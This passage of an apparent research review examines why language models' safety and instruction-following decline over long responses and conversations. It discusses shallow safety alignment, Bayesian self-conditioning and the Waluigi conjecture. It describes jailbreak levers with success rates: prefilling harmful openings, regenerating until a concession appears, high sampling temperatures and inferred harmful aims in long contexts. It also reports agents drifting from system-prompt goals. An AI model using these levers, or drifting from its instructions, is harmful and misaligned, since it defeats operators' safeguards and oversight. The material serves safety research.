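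Zhang and colleagues' figures have weaknesses. The right answer to every check was no, so a general tendency to answer no would have inflated the figures. A fresh session removes the earlier mistake but also makes the question simpler, and they didn't test the effect of changing only the first word. The models are now old, and even then, asking them to think step by step removed all the errors about senators and left error rates of at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. Among the remaining wrong answers, though, snowballing was about as common as before.

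### A careful speaker and a lax one

For safety, the hidden variable that matters is the kind of speaker producing the text. Suppose a model's training data contain careful speakers, who concede something harmful in 10% of sentences, and lax speakers, who do so in 50%. Given a certain prompt, the model starts with a probability of 0.95 that the speaker is careful and 0.05 that the speaker is lax. The probability that the speaker concedes something harmful in the first sentence is then 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.12.

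If it does, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a lax speaker to 0.025/0.12, or 0.21, and the chance of another concession to 0.18. Further concessions continue the pattern:

| Concessions so far, with no safe sentences | Probability that the speaker is lax | Chance that the next sentence concedes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.45 |

Each concession multiplies the odds that the speaker is lax by five (0.5/0.1). A safe sentence multiplies them by 0.56 (0.5/0.9), so it takes about three safe sentences to undo one concession.

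The same calculation appears in research on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derive a formula for how probable the next example becomes after n examples of the same kind. In its simplest form, with the numbers above, it reads

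(0.05 × 0.5ⁿ⁺¹ + 0.95 × 0.1ⁿ⁺¹) / (0.05 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.95 × 0.1ⁿ),

which produces the last column of the table. Their full version multiplies n by a fitted coefficient, because real examples differ in how much they teach. They fitted it to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction and safety training, using prompts that contained many examples of harmful behaviour. The training had lowered the model's prior probability of harmful behaviour, but the model still learned that behaviour from examples just as readily.

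A lower prior on the lax speaker gives limited protection, because each concession multiplies the odds that the speaker is lax. If safety training cut that prior tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.005, the two speakers would become equally probable after about 3.3 concessions instead of 1.8. The lower prior would also make the first concession less likely, but only slightly in this example, because most first concessions come from the careful speaker.

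Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found this pattern with personas. They filled the context of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered as, for example, a psychopath would, and then measured its next answer. Agreement with the persona rose slowly, then suddenly, and then levelled off. Bayesian updating predicts such a curve, because

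log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio,

and converting log odds to a probability gives an S-shape. Their fitted model, in which each further example adds a little less evidence than the last, predicted held-out behaviour with a correlation of 0.98. The experimenters chose all these answers, however, so the study shows what text in the assistant's place can do, not how often a model would write such text by itself.

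### Why the average need not rise

The table follows only those runs in which every sentence concedes, and fewer than 1% of runs open with three concessions. After one safe sentence, the chance of a concession falls from 0.12 to 0.111. Averaged over the model's own samples, the chance for the second sentence is

0.12 × 0.183 + 0.88 × 0.111 = 0.12.

The average stays at 0.12 for every later sentence. Sampling one sentence at a time from this model produces the same distribution of texts as picking a speaker at the start and letting that speaker write everything. About 95% of runs read like the careful speaker and 5% like the lax one, so the average at any position is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.12. The drift curve S(t) is therefore flat at 0.88, even though the model conditions on every word it has written.

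Self-conditioning widens the spread between runs. If each sentence independently had a 0.12 probability of containing a concession, fewer than one in a million fifty-sentence runs would contain twenty or more. In the two-speaker model, nearly 5% of runs do. A developer who cares most about the worst conversations should worry about this wider spread even if the average stays the same.

A model that treated its own sentences as interventions would behave like the independent case, because its text would never change the probability it assigns to either speaker. Its worst runs would be much milder, but it would also sample its character again at every sentence, so it could not hold a consistent position. Coherence requires some self-conditioning, which makes the model slightly safer in 95% of runs here.

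Swapping a model's earlier replies can therefore show that its own words affect what it writes next, but not that it drifts. In the example, the chance of a concession is 0.45 after three concessions and 0.10 after three safe sentences, so the swap would show a large effect even though there is no drift.

### What could raise the average

One possibility is that speakers in the training text turn from careful to lax more often than the reverse. Suppose a careful speaker turns lax with probability 0.01 after each sentence and never turns back. The average chance of a concession then rises from 0.12 to 0.27 by the fifty-first sentence. The model's inference is still correct, because it predicts how such speakers behave. For the average to stay at 0.12, lax speakers would have to turn careful at 19 times the rate at which careful speakers turn lax, because careful speakers start out 19 times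 as common.

The sampling method can also disturb the balance. At a temperature of 2, the software takes the square root of each probability and rescales, which makes unlikely options more common. A concession with a probability of 0.12 then comes up 27% of the time. The model still treats each concession as evidence of a lax speaker, so its average probability for the next one rises to 0.13 and keeps rising. If the software instead always chose the more probable option, the model in this example would never concede.

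Users can also raise the average chance of a concession. A user's message is real evidence, and if messages like it are three times as common in conversations with lax speakers, it raises the chance from 0.12 to about 0.15. A user can also raise the chance without writing anything, by regenerating the first sentence until it contains a concession. The chance of a concession in the next sentence is then 0.18.

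Finally, the model may not update consistently. In the two-speaker example, the chance of a concession is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether real language models have this property. They gave models the results of 50 coin flips, had them generate many continuations, and compared the drift in the averages with that of a reference Bayesian model.

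Over 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the expected range, although GPT-4 left it for two of the three coins. Over 100 flips, models left it more often. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly left the range even on short runs, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues call this "introspective hallucination" because the model's average prediction changes although it has received no new information. The experiment shows that self-generated text can shift a model's average prediction, but not that it shifts towards harm, because neither side of a coin is safer than the other.

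Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran a similar test in which a model answered each multiple-choice question repeatedly in the same context. Llama-3.1-8B's average answer probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled, but on a test of common sense, the answer it favoured over a long sequence was right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when it answered once. The unusual instruction to keep answering may have caused some of that loss. Starting the sequence with five answers that the model had given independently removed much of the drift and restored accuracy to 78%.

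Reasoning in prose departs from the martingale in another way. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had a judge model rate how strongly each step of a reasoning trace supported a conclusion, and then fitted

change in belief = M × current belief + constant.

For a consistent Bayesian, M is zero. M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, system prompt and subject, averaging 0.04 on forecasting questions and 0.10 on questions of value. With M = 0.10, if one belief starts 0.4 above another, the gap widens by 0.04 on average at each step. He et al. call this "belief entrenchment".

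Entrenchment would make a lean towards either complying or refusing harder to reverse. It would widen the spread of these leans more than correct updating would, but it would raise the average rate of harm only if leans towards complying grew more than leans towards refusing.

### Are bad personas absorbing?

A well-known conjecture holds that the two directions are very unequal. Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, calls the well-behaved character a "luigi" and its opposite a "waluigi", after the video-game figures. Nardo argues that polite text never rules out a waluigi, because a waluigi can pretend to be good, but a single rude or rebellious line permanently rules out a luigi, which has no reason to act badly. Nardo concludes that bad personas are attractors, and that a long enough conversation will end in one. According to LessWrong's entry *Waluigi effect*, one suspected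 cause is the fictional trope of a character who turns out to have been evil all along.

Nardo's evidence came from transcripts of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which turned hostile in some conversations and did not turn friendly again. People share such transcripts because they are striking, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

The argument also has a gap, which readers pointed out in the comments. Suppose a luigi always writes A, a waluigi writes A or B with equal probability, and each is equally likely at the start. Every A doubles the odds in favour of the luigi. A single B shows permanently that the persona is a waluigi, but the chance of ever seeing one approaches only 50%, the prior probability of a waluigi. So even if a model can never leave a bad persona, the average rate of bad behaviour across runs can stay flat as outputs get longer.

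Other commenters replied that a model can only use a limited context. If the context holds only the last ten outputs, the probability of a waluigi can't fall below 1/1,025, however long the good behaviour lasts. If a waluigi writes only B after its first B, a switch is then certain eventually, and takes about 2,050 outputs on average in this example. But the wait roughly doubles with each further output that fits in the context. If a hundred fit, the chance of a switch at any step is below 10⁻³⁰, so the limited context can't explain drift within conversations that fit in a modern context window.

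The premise that good characters never act badly is also doubtful. Fiction has many heroes who pretend to be villains and villains who reform, and the careful speaker in the earlier example concedes in one sentence out of ten. One commenter got ChatGPT, playing a rebel, to start explaining how to hot-wire a car, but the same reply ended with a warning that this is illegal, and ChatGPT refused the next forbidden request. Nardo accepted in the discussion that the transitions "aren't inevitable" and that a model can also get stuck in harmless states, such as repeating one word forever.

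## The shallow-training account: safety training changes mainly the first tokens

On the inference account, one concession leads to another because a pretrained model predicts that text will stay consistent. Safety training could in principle counteract this by making the model likely to stop at any point in a harmful answer. According to the shallow-training account, safety training mostly changes how the model begins a response. After the opening, the model continues much as it would have without safety training, so the text already written largely determines whether the rest is safe.

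Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named this problem "shallow safety alignment" in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. An example shows how it can go unnoticed. Suppose that before safety training, a model starts its answer to the request about the neighbour's garage with "Sure" half the time, and then gives full instructions with probability 0.8. By the chain rule, the probability of the harmful answer is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If training cuts the probability of "Sure" to 0.001 and changes nothing else, the total falls to 0.0008. The model now looks very safe, but when an answer does start with "Sure", the full instructions still follow 80% of the time.

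### How little a refusal needs

Qi and colleagues tested models on 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has had safety training, began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the experimenters started its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Gemma-7B, the same opening reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had apparently learned in pretraining that compliance rarely follows a refusal, so safety training can achieve most of its effect by changing the first few words of a response.

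Conversely, a harmful opening can make a safety-trained model answer harmfully. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers to the plain requests, but it gave them in 42.1% of cases when its response already contained the first five tokens of a harmful answer. With 40 tokens in place, the rate rose to 57.0%, so the first five accounted for most of the increase. The model still avoided harm in 43% of cases with 40 tokens, which may reflect safety training that affects more than the first tokens. However, the base model also answered harmlessly about 31% of the time with no opening supplied.

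A fine-tuning experiment gives more direct evidence that the opening of a response matters most. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples made it answer harmfully in 88.9% of cases. When Qi and colleagues added a penalty that mainly limited changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens, the same training raised the rate to only 4.6%.

They suggest that ordinary training data explain this shallowness. People don't write examples that start to answer a harmful request and then refuse. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own responses, but a model that nearly always opens with a refusal produces few harmful beginnings, so it is rarely penalised for continuing one. The exposure-bias account describes the same gap in the training data, but here the model continues a half-finished harmful answer competently instead of being confused by it.

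### Measuring the depth of safety training

To measure depth, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers written by another model and fed them, token by token, to an aligned model (one with safety and chat training) and its base version. At position k of answer y to request x, they computed the KL divergence between the two models' predictions:

D(k) = Σ_v p_aligned(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) · log [p_aligned(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) / p_base(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)],

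where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Both models condition on identical text, so D(k) shows how much the later training changed the prediction at that point. For both the Llama-2 and the Gemma models they tested, the average was much higher over the first few tokens than afterwards.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) later found that the divergence for Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 at later positions. The curve has the same shape as the earlier one but doesn't reach zero.

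D(k) is hard to interpret whether it is high or low. Much of the divergence may concern style, since Bach and colleagues found that the tokens the base model favoured more than the aligned one were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. A small divergence can also hide a large difference in safety. Suppose that, from twenty tokens into a set of instructions, the base model would break off and refuse with probability 0.01 at each token, and the aligned model with probability 0.03. The divergence at each token, counting only whether the model refuses or continues, is about 0.013. Yet over the next fifty tokens, the aligned model would refuse in 78% of cases and the base model in 39%.

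### Why later tokens produce a weak training signal

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a mathematical explanation for the shape of the curve. It concerns the gradient, which determines how each training example changes the model's weights:

1. Safety training shows the model a harmful request and a refusal, and raises the probability of each token in the refusal given the tokens before it.
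2. If the model already gives the correct token a probability near 1, there is little left to correct, and the gradient is small.
3. The base model doesn't expect a refusal. But once the refusal has begun, it predicts the rest confidently, so the large gradients come from the opening.
4. A confident prediction is also hard to shift indirectly, when training on other tokens changes the weights. Since the base model continues harmful answers confidently too, those continuations change little.
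5. After a small update, the later predictions are still confident, so the same reasoning applies to the next update.

The theorem assumes that the base model becomes almost certain of every later token. For any ε > 0, however small, there must be a position t_c such that

p_base(yₜ₊₁ | x, y₁, …, yₜ) > 1 − ε for every t > t_c.

This assumption must hold for both the refusals and the harmful answers in the training data. The gradient from each later token of a refusal is then smaller than C√(2ε)/(1 − ε), where C is an upper limit on how strongly the model's output scores respond to changes in its weights. With ε = 0.01, the bound is about 0.14C.

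Lyu and colleagues checked the assumption on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off around 0.5, well below 1. They call this a "soft" version of the assumption and point out that 0.5 is high for an exact token when many wordings would work.

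That is a fair point about language, but the bound is still uninformative at ε = 0.5. It equals 2C there, while the gradient from any single token, however unexpected, can't exceed about 1.41C. Direct calculation gives a tighter limit, 1.41C × (1 − p) for a token with probability p, which is 0.71C at p = 0.5. Later tokens would therefore have a weaker effect than very surprising ones, but far from a negligible one, and a refusal can contain hundreds of them. An average of 0.5 may also combine many near-certain tokens with some uncertain ones that still produce large gradients.

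The theorem also holds only for a limited amount of training. For a given number of steps, the highest learning rate it allows is proportional to √(ε + ε₂) − √ε, where ε₂ is the largest change in later predictions that still counts as shallow. With ε₂ = 0.1, this limit is about 3.4 times as high at ε = 0.01 as at ε = 0.5. It therefore takes more training to change confident predictions, but enough training could still change them. The theorem shows how shallow alignment could arise, but it doesn't show that it arose this way in real models.

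Other work supports the premise that text becomes more predictable as it grows. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the "branching factor", roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. It usually fell during generation, and an experiment that substituted different prefixes suggested that this came largely from the model conditioning on its own text rather than from alignment training. Unexpected text could temporarily reverse the fall. Alignment training had its largest effect at the beginning, where it cut the branching factor from 12 to 1.2 in one case. These results concern predictability, and a predictable continuation can be safe or harmful.

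Lyu and colleagues also tested additional ordinary refusal training by training Llama-2-7B-Chat for ten further epochs on the 256 requests paired with refusals, mixed with harmless examples. The model still failed to refuse in 75.3% of cases when its response already contained 25 tokens of a harmful answer. Their proposed method looks for points in a response where the model most strongly favors continuing harmful text over refusing, and trains it to return to a refusal from there. This reduced the failure rate to 6.5%. So training can change the model's behavior on later tokens when the examples require it to switch from harmful text to a refusal.

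### When the harm is already settled

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that later tokens are nearly certain. Young's argument concerns reinforcement learning that scores a whole response for harm. Let hₜ be the expected harm score after the first t tokens. The contribution of position t to the gradient is the average of

Cov(hₜ, ∇ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)).

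A token produces a training signal only if choosing a different one would have changed the expected harm. At the start of a response, choosing "Sure" instead of "I can't" might raise the expected harm from 0.01 to 0.9, so the signal is strong. If the first ten tokens fully determine the harm score, every choice after them has the same expected harm and the gradient is zero. Young calls the point where this happens the "harm horizon".

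Whether real responses have such a sharp horizon depends on how the reward model scores them. A response that stops after one vague step of instructions should be less harmful than a complete guide. If the reward model scores it that way, later tokens still affect the reward. But the training signal may be weak, because the model rarely produces such responses during training.

Young also explains why a divergence above zero at later tokens, such as the one Bach and colleagues measured, doesn't prove that safety training is deep. All positions share the same weights, so training the model on the first tokens can incidentally change its later predictions in ways unrelated to harm. Young recommends instead measuring how likely the model is to recover from a harmful prefix.

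### Training that reaches further

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) suggests that Young goes too far in concluding that standard training objectives can't produce deep alignment, however well developers optimise them. Kumar and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one, while limiting how far the model moves from a reference copy. They kept this loss but presented the pairs in order of difficulty, over three stages, and updated the reference copy after each stage. A pair counted as easy if the untrained model's answer was already closer to the safe response than to the unsafe one.

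They measured depth on 200 unsafe responses by calculating the suppression of each token:

δ(t) = log p_unaligned(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log p_aligned(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Suppression, unlike the KL divergence, depends only on the token that comes next in the unsafe response. Averaged over three models, the mean suppression at positions 20 to 100 was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the curriculum. Standard DPO therefore made a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely (e^3.3), and the curriculum made it about 8,100 times less likely (e^9.0). So even standard DPO changed much more than the opening.

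One likely reason is that DPO's training data include complete harmful answers, which the model learns to avoid token by token. Young counts DPO among the methods the theory covers, but the proof assumes that the model generates its own training responses.

Suppressing one recorded answer doesn't guarantee a refusal, because the model might give the same harmful information in other words. In a more practical test, where the response was started with part of a harmful answer, the attack's success rate fell from 60.0% to 23.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 41.6% to 29.1% for LLaMA-3-8B. These reductions are substantial but smaller than the suppression figures might suggest. All three models had their original safety training removed beforehand, so these figures don't show how deep the safety training of released models goes.

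Two newer methods train models to reason about safety before answering, and they change the KL curve in different ways. With *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), the divergence from the base model stays high throughout responses to safety-related prompts and low on general ones. With *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses a request before deciding how to respond. The divergence between versions with and without safety training spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. This second result fits Young's theory well, since training seems to act where the outcome is decided, even if that comes after the first token.

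### Signs of harm deep inside a response

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, looked for safety-relevant information inside models that had already begun a harmful answer. In a chat model's input, a short set of markers called a header marks the start of each assistant turn. Zhang and colleagues inserted this header again in the middle of a response and examined the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it uses to compute its next prediction.

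At the start of a response, the hidden states for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped. As the response grew, they became easier to tell apart at the inserted header but harder at the last ordinary token. A linear classifier using the header states identified harmful responses with over 99.5% accuracy across several model families.

The header also changed what the models wrote. With 500 tokens of a harmful answer already in place, Gemma-2-9B refused to continue in at most 1.3% of cases on each of four test sets. When the experimenters inserted the header and let the model write a few more tokens, it refused in 79% to 94% of cases. Without the header, Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens. With it, the model refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens.

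This counts against the simplest version of the shallow-training account, in which little of a model's safety training remains available after the opening of its response. Hundreds of tokens later, the model still has the information needed to recognise harm and the ability to refuse, but the two seem not to be connected during ordinary continuation.

A modified version of the account is still plausible, and even gains some support. The header marks where refusals begin in the training data, so inserting it acts like starting a new response. Safety training would then be tied to the start of a turn, wherever it occurs, rather than to a fixed number of tokens. Pretraining alone might also explain the classifier result, since a longer harmful answer contains more evidence of harm and pretraining might teach a model to represent that evidence. A classifier can show that this information is available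 without showing that the model uses it.

### Where does the first bad token come from?

Shallow training can explain why a harmful beginning persists, but not why a model would write one unforced. In Qi and colleagues' first test, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers to plain requests. Unlucky sampling can produce a harmful opening instead of a refusal, and they obtained harmful answers to 54.9% of the requests by varying the sampling settings. But that was a deliberate attack, and occasional bad openings wouldn't make safety decline as a response gets longer. If 2% of responses begin by complying and a few of those later recover, the share of safe text stays level or rises slightly.

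The drift curve S(t) falls within a response only if answers that began safely later turn harmful. Firm refusals seldom do this, even in the base models. Partly helpful answers seem more vulnerable, because they can start with harmless general information and never reach a point where the model learned to refuse. If such answers turned harmful with probability 0.001 per token and never turned back, 39% would be harmful after 500 tokens. Shallow training would explain why so little keeps that probability low. Something else, such as the influence of the request or the model's inference about who is speaking, would have to explain why the answers move towards harm.

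The account explains long conversations less well. Every reply starts with a new header, and safety training should be strongest in the first tokens after it, yet Salmani and Lewis found that the share of safe replies fell steeply over fifty-one turns. The earlier conversation must somehow have made the openings of later replies less safe. Harmful text from the model doesn't always have this effect. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, a new header restored refusals after 500 tokens of harmful text. But Salmani and Lewis's conversations were much longer, and a simulated user kept pressing for the harmful answer.

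## Is it the length of the context or what the model wrote in it?

By the fiftieth reply in a conversation, the context is long and contains a lot of text the model wrote. If safe behaviour weakens in any long context, that text may matter only because it makes the context longer.

### Do instructions fade with distance?

Companies usually put a chatbot's rules in a system prompt, a set of instructions at the start of the context. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how long models keep following these instructions. They gave two copies of a chatbot different system prompts, such as an instruction to reply in French, and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. To score a round, they replaced the other copy's message with a fixed question and ran a short program on the answer, for example to detect its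 language. In a test of 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its system prompt as the rounds went on. It also began to follow the other copy's instructions, which it could only have picked up from that copy's messages.

The researchers suspected the attention mechanism. To produce each new token, a transformer takes weighted averages of information from the earlier tokens. The weights add up to 1, so every added token competes with the system prompt. If α(t, i) is the weight that token i receives at step t, the system prompt's share is

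π(t) = Σ α(t, i), summed over the tokens i of the system prompt.

If every token had equal weight, a 100-token system prompt would have 10% of the total weight in a 1,000-token context and 2.5% in a 4,000-token context.

In the attention head that the paper plots for LLaMA2-7B, a smaller relative of the chatbot, the system prompt's share of attention stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one reply to the next. Length alone can't explain that pattern, because the context also grows during a reply. For a simplified transformer, Li and colleagues prove that text the model generates stays within a narrow range of internal states, while text from someone else can widen that range. On this view, the system prompt loses attention mainly because the other speaker keeps adding text.

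They describe their evidence as "merely the co-occurrence" of drift and falling attention. They also built a method that raises attention to the system prompt during generation, and it gave a better trade-off between following the prompt and general performance than two alternatives. This doesn't show that falling attention caused the drift, because extra attention could help whatever the cause was.

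If drift came only from distance from the instruction, repeating the instruction should stop it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase et al., 2026) tested this in 1,200 conversations in which GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models played a student with ADHD. Repeating the full description of the student reduced drift by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22–27%. Instructions about the particular behaviours that had drifted reduced it by 87%. However, each repetition stayed in the context for only one reply, and when repetitions were scheduled, there were only three in a conversation with 14 replies from the model. Most replies therefore came without one, so we can't infer from the remaining drift how well the model follows an instruction it has just read.

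### Long contexts that the model did not write

Safety can decline in a long context that contains none of the model's own text. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, placed 100 harmful requests in long passages from books. In one condition the text stated the request outright. In three others, the model had to infer the harmful aim from separate pieces of the text. A judge model counted a response as unsafe only if it fully carried out the request. These are the percentages of safe responses, with the three inferred conditions averaged:

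| Model | Stated, no added text | Stated, 64,000 tokens | Inferred, no added text | Inferred, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100 | 99 | 89 | 48 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 98 | 91 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 81 | 52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 85 | 78 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 55 | 27 | 6 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 100 | 100 | 44 | 60 |
| Average of 15 models | 100 | 95 | 55 | 42 |

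GPT-OSS-20B's safety fell from 89% to 48% as the context grew, although the model had written none of that context, so conditioning on a long history of its own text can't have caused the drop. But longer contexts reduced safety only slightly when the request was explicit, except in a few models such as Gemini 3 Flash. On inferred requests, three of the 15 models became safer as the context grew, one of them by less than a percentage point.

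When Fu and colleagues scattered harmless aims in the same way, GPT-OSS-20B reconstructed them in 95–100% of cases at every length. Losing track of the pieces therefore does not fully explain why the models refused less often when the aim was harmful.

A long conversation can resemble either condition. A user who keeps repeating a harmful request leaves it explicit, and most models should then remain largely safe. But some of the mild-looking messages late in Salmani and Lewis's conversations may have been harmful requests only when read with earlier messages, which is closer to the inferred condition.

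Harmful text also usually makes up a smaller share of a longer context. *LongGuard* (2026) separates this dilution from the effect of length itself in safety classifiers, which are models that label text as safe or unsafe. When harmless text surrounded an unsafe passage, the classifiers' detection rate fell from 76% at about 250 tokens to 25% at 32,000. When copies of the unsafe passage filled the same space, the rate fell only from about 85% to about 68%, so most of the loss came from dilution. Dilution is a poor explanation for the decline that Salmani and Lewis found, because their simulated user pursued the harmful request throughout. However, a classifier that reads whole transcripts may miss harm in long ones, which would make drift look smaller than it is.

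The topic of the added text may matter too. *LongSafety* (2025) suggests, based on individual cases, that a long document on a sensitive topic can prompt the model to recall related harmful knowledge and distract it from the harmfulness of an instruction. That would be an effect of content, even though the model wrote none of the text.

### Adding numbers for a hundred turns

Sinha and colleagues separate the effect of length from the effect of the model's mistakes by rewriting the history in a running-total task. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user names one word, and the model adds its number to the total. An answer counts as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was already wrong. For example, if the total should be 40 but the model has said 38, and the next word is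 worth 7, then 45 counts as correct. Without this rule, one early mistake could make every later answer count as wrong, even if the model added perfectly from then on.

Nearly all the models did the first addition almost perfectly, but their accuracy per turn declined as the task went on. Even Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models in the first experiment, was less than 50% likely to get through 15 turns without a mistake.

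Let A(1) be accuracy in the first turn, A_correct(100) accuracy in turn 100 after a history with no mistakes, and A_errors(100) accuracy in turn 100 after an equally long history with mistakes. The total loss then splits into two parts:

A(1) − A_errors(100) = [A(1) − A_correct(100)] + [A_correct(100) − A_errors(100)].

The first bracket is the drop in score due to length, and the second is the drop due to mistakes in the history. For example, if a model scored 99% at the start, 90% after a correct history and 60% after a flawed one, it would have lost 9 points to length and 30 to mistakes.

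Both longer contexts and errors in them reduced accuracy. Smaller models were less accurate in turn 100 than in turn 1 even when the history was correct. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) stayed almost perfect over 100 turns with a correct history, but became less accurate as the share of errors in the history rose. Errors in the history did not have this effect on models trained to think before answering.

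A model that has 99 correct answers in its context may be more likely to give another correct one, just as a run of refusals can make another refusal more likely. This could hide some of the drop in accuracy caused by length. But it would not explain why the largest models got worse when errors replaced correct answers in a context of about the same length.

The result for large models fits the inference account better than the exposure-bias account. If unfamiliar text caused the errors, a model that generalises better should be less affected. Under the inference account, the model is predicting what usually follows, and a larger model may be better at recognising that a history full of mistakes comes from someone who makes mistakes, and so predict more of them. Sinha and colleagues suggest this explanation, but their experiment doesn't test it directly.

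They also tried keeping only the most recent turns in Gemma 3 12B's context, and the model stayed accurate for longer as they kept fewer. This is a useful remedy when each step needs only the last total, but it is weak evidence about the cause, because deleting old turns both shortens the context and removes mistakes. Asking models to recheck their earlier answers had mixed results. It helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks used up the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed.

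To see whether this also happens in practical tasks, Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world) resembled self-conditioning, for example when an agent repeated a search that had already failed. These figures depend on their judgement, and nobody reran the tasks with the mistakes removed.

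### A trading agent that has to change course

Arike and colleagues asked a similar question about goals. In the hardest version of their simulation, the system prompt tells the agent to maximise profit until the firm manages $5 billion, and then to minimise emissions. The first phase lasts up to 64 simulated quarters, so by the time the agent should switch, its context is full of its own profit-seeking trades.

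Drift through action is again the shortfall in goal-aligned investment compared with a baseline run, here one with no profit phase and no pressure. A negative shortfall counts as zero. A second score measures drift through inaction, meaning that the agent fails to sell what it bought earlier. If ψ is the share of the final portfolio still in high-emission stocks, this score is

max(0, ψ_test − ψ_baseline).

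Neither score can go below zero, so random variation alone produces a little apparent drift. If one run is 0.1 below its baseline and another is 0.1 above, the average score is 0.05 rather than zero. Small scores are therefore weak evidence of drift, but random variation can't explain the large ones.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched goals almost perfectly. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku drifted more the longer the profit phase had lasted. To find out why, Arike and colleagues changed the history in several ways.

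They first replaced the whole profit phase with one user message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower than with the real history and rose only slightly with length, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell stocks. Distance from the system prompt therefore explains little of the drift. But a model can easily ignore one block of repeated text, and the block adds no turns. In the 2024 study of system prompts, attention dropped between turns, so this test might miss that effect.

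Next, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies, its tool calls and the tools' outputs with random strings. Drift increased with the amount of noise, and the models that had drifted most with real histories tended to drift most here too. Arike and colleagues take this as a sign that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, but call the evidence "only suggestive" because most of the correlations between the two sets of scores were not statistically significant. Each correlation was calculated from five points, so it has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. The six they could calculate ranged from 0.16 to 0.89, and only one exceeded that threshold.

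In the noise test, the drift score also picks up loss of competence, because an agent that copies random strings can't call its trading tools, so it buys nothing and gets the maximum score. By contrast, an agent that keeps buying oil stocks after it should have stopped is still trading competently, but for the wrong goal. The test shows that text in the agent's turns can override instructions, but not that past profit-seeking leads to more profit-seeking.

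Swapping histories between models tests this more directly. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from a profit phase written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it continued from its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought some of the wrong stocks after GPT-4o mini's histories, which it never did after its own. The differences were usually not significant, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did much better than GPT-4o mini when both were given the same history. Both models had pursued profit in that phase, as instructed, so Claude's histories may have helped because of the reasoning in them, such as reminders of the goal to come. *Inherited Goal Drift* later used similar swaps with newer agents.

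Finally, they emptied the context when the profit phase ended, but kept the system prompt and the portfolio. Drift then no longer grew significantly with the length of that phase, so holding a large, complicated portfolio was not the cause. Like Sinha and colleagues' deletions, this shortened the context and removed the user's messages and the agent's words at the same time.

Copying earlier behaviour can also help an agent stick to its goal. When the agent had only one goal, worded forcefully, it drifted very little under pressure from emails and news. Arike and colleagues suggest that it could repeat its early, correct trades. The same tendency would then help an agent keep its initial goal but hinder it when it has to switch to another.

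### Real coding sessions

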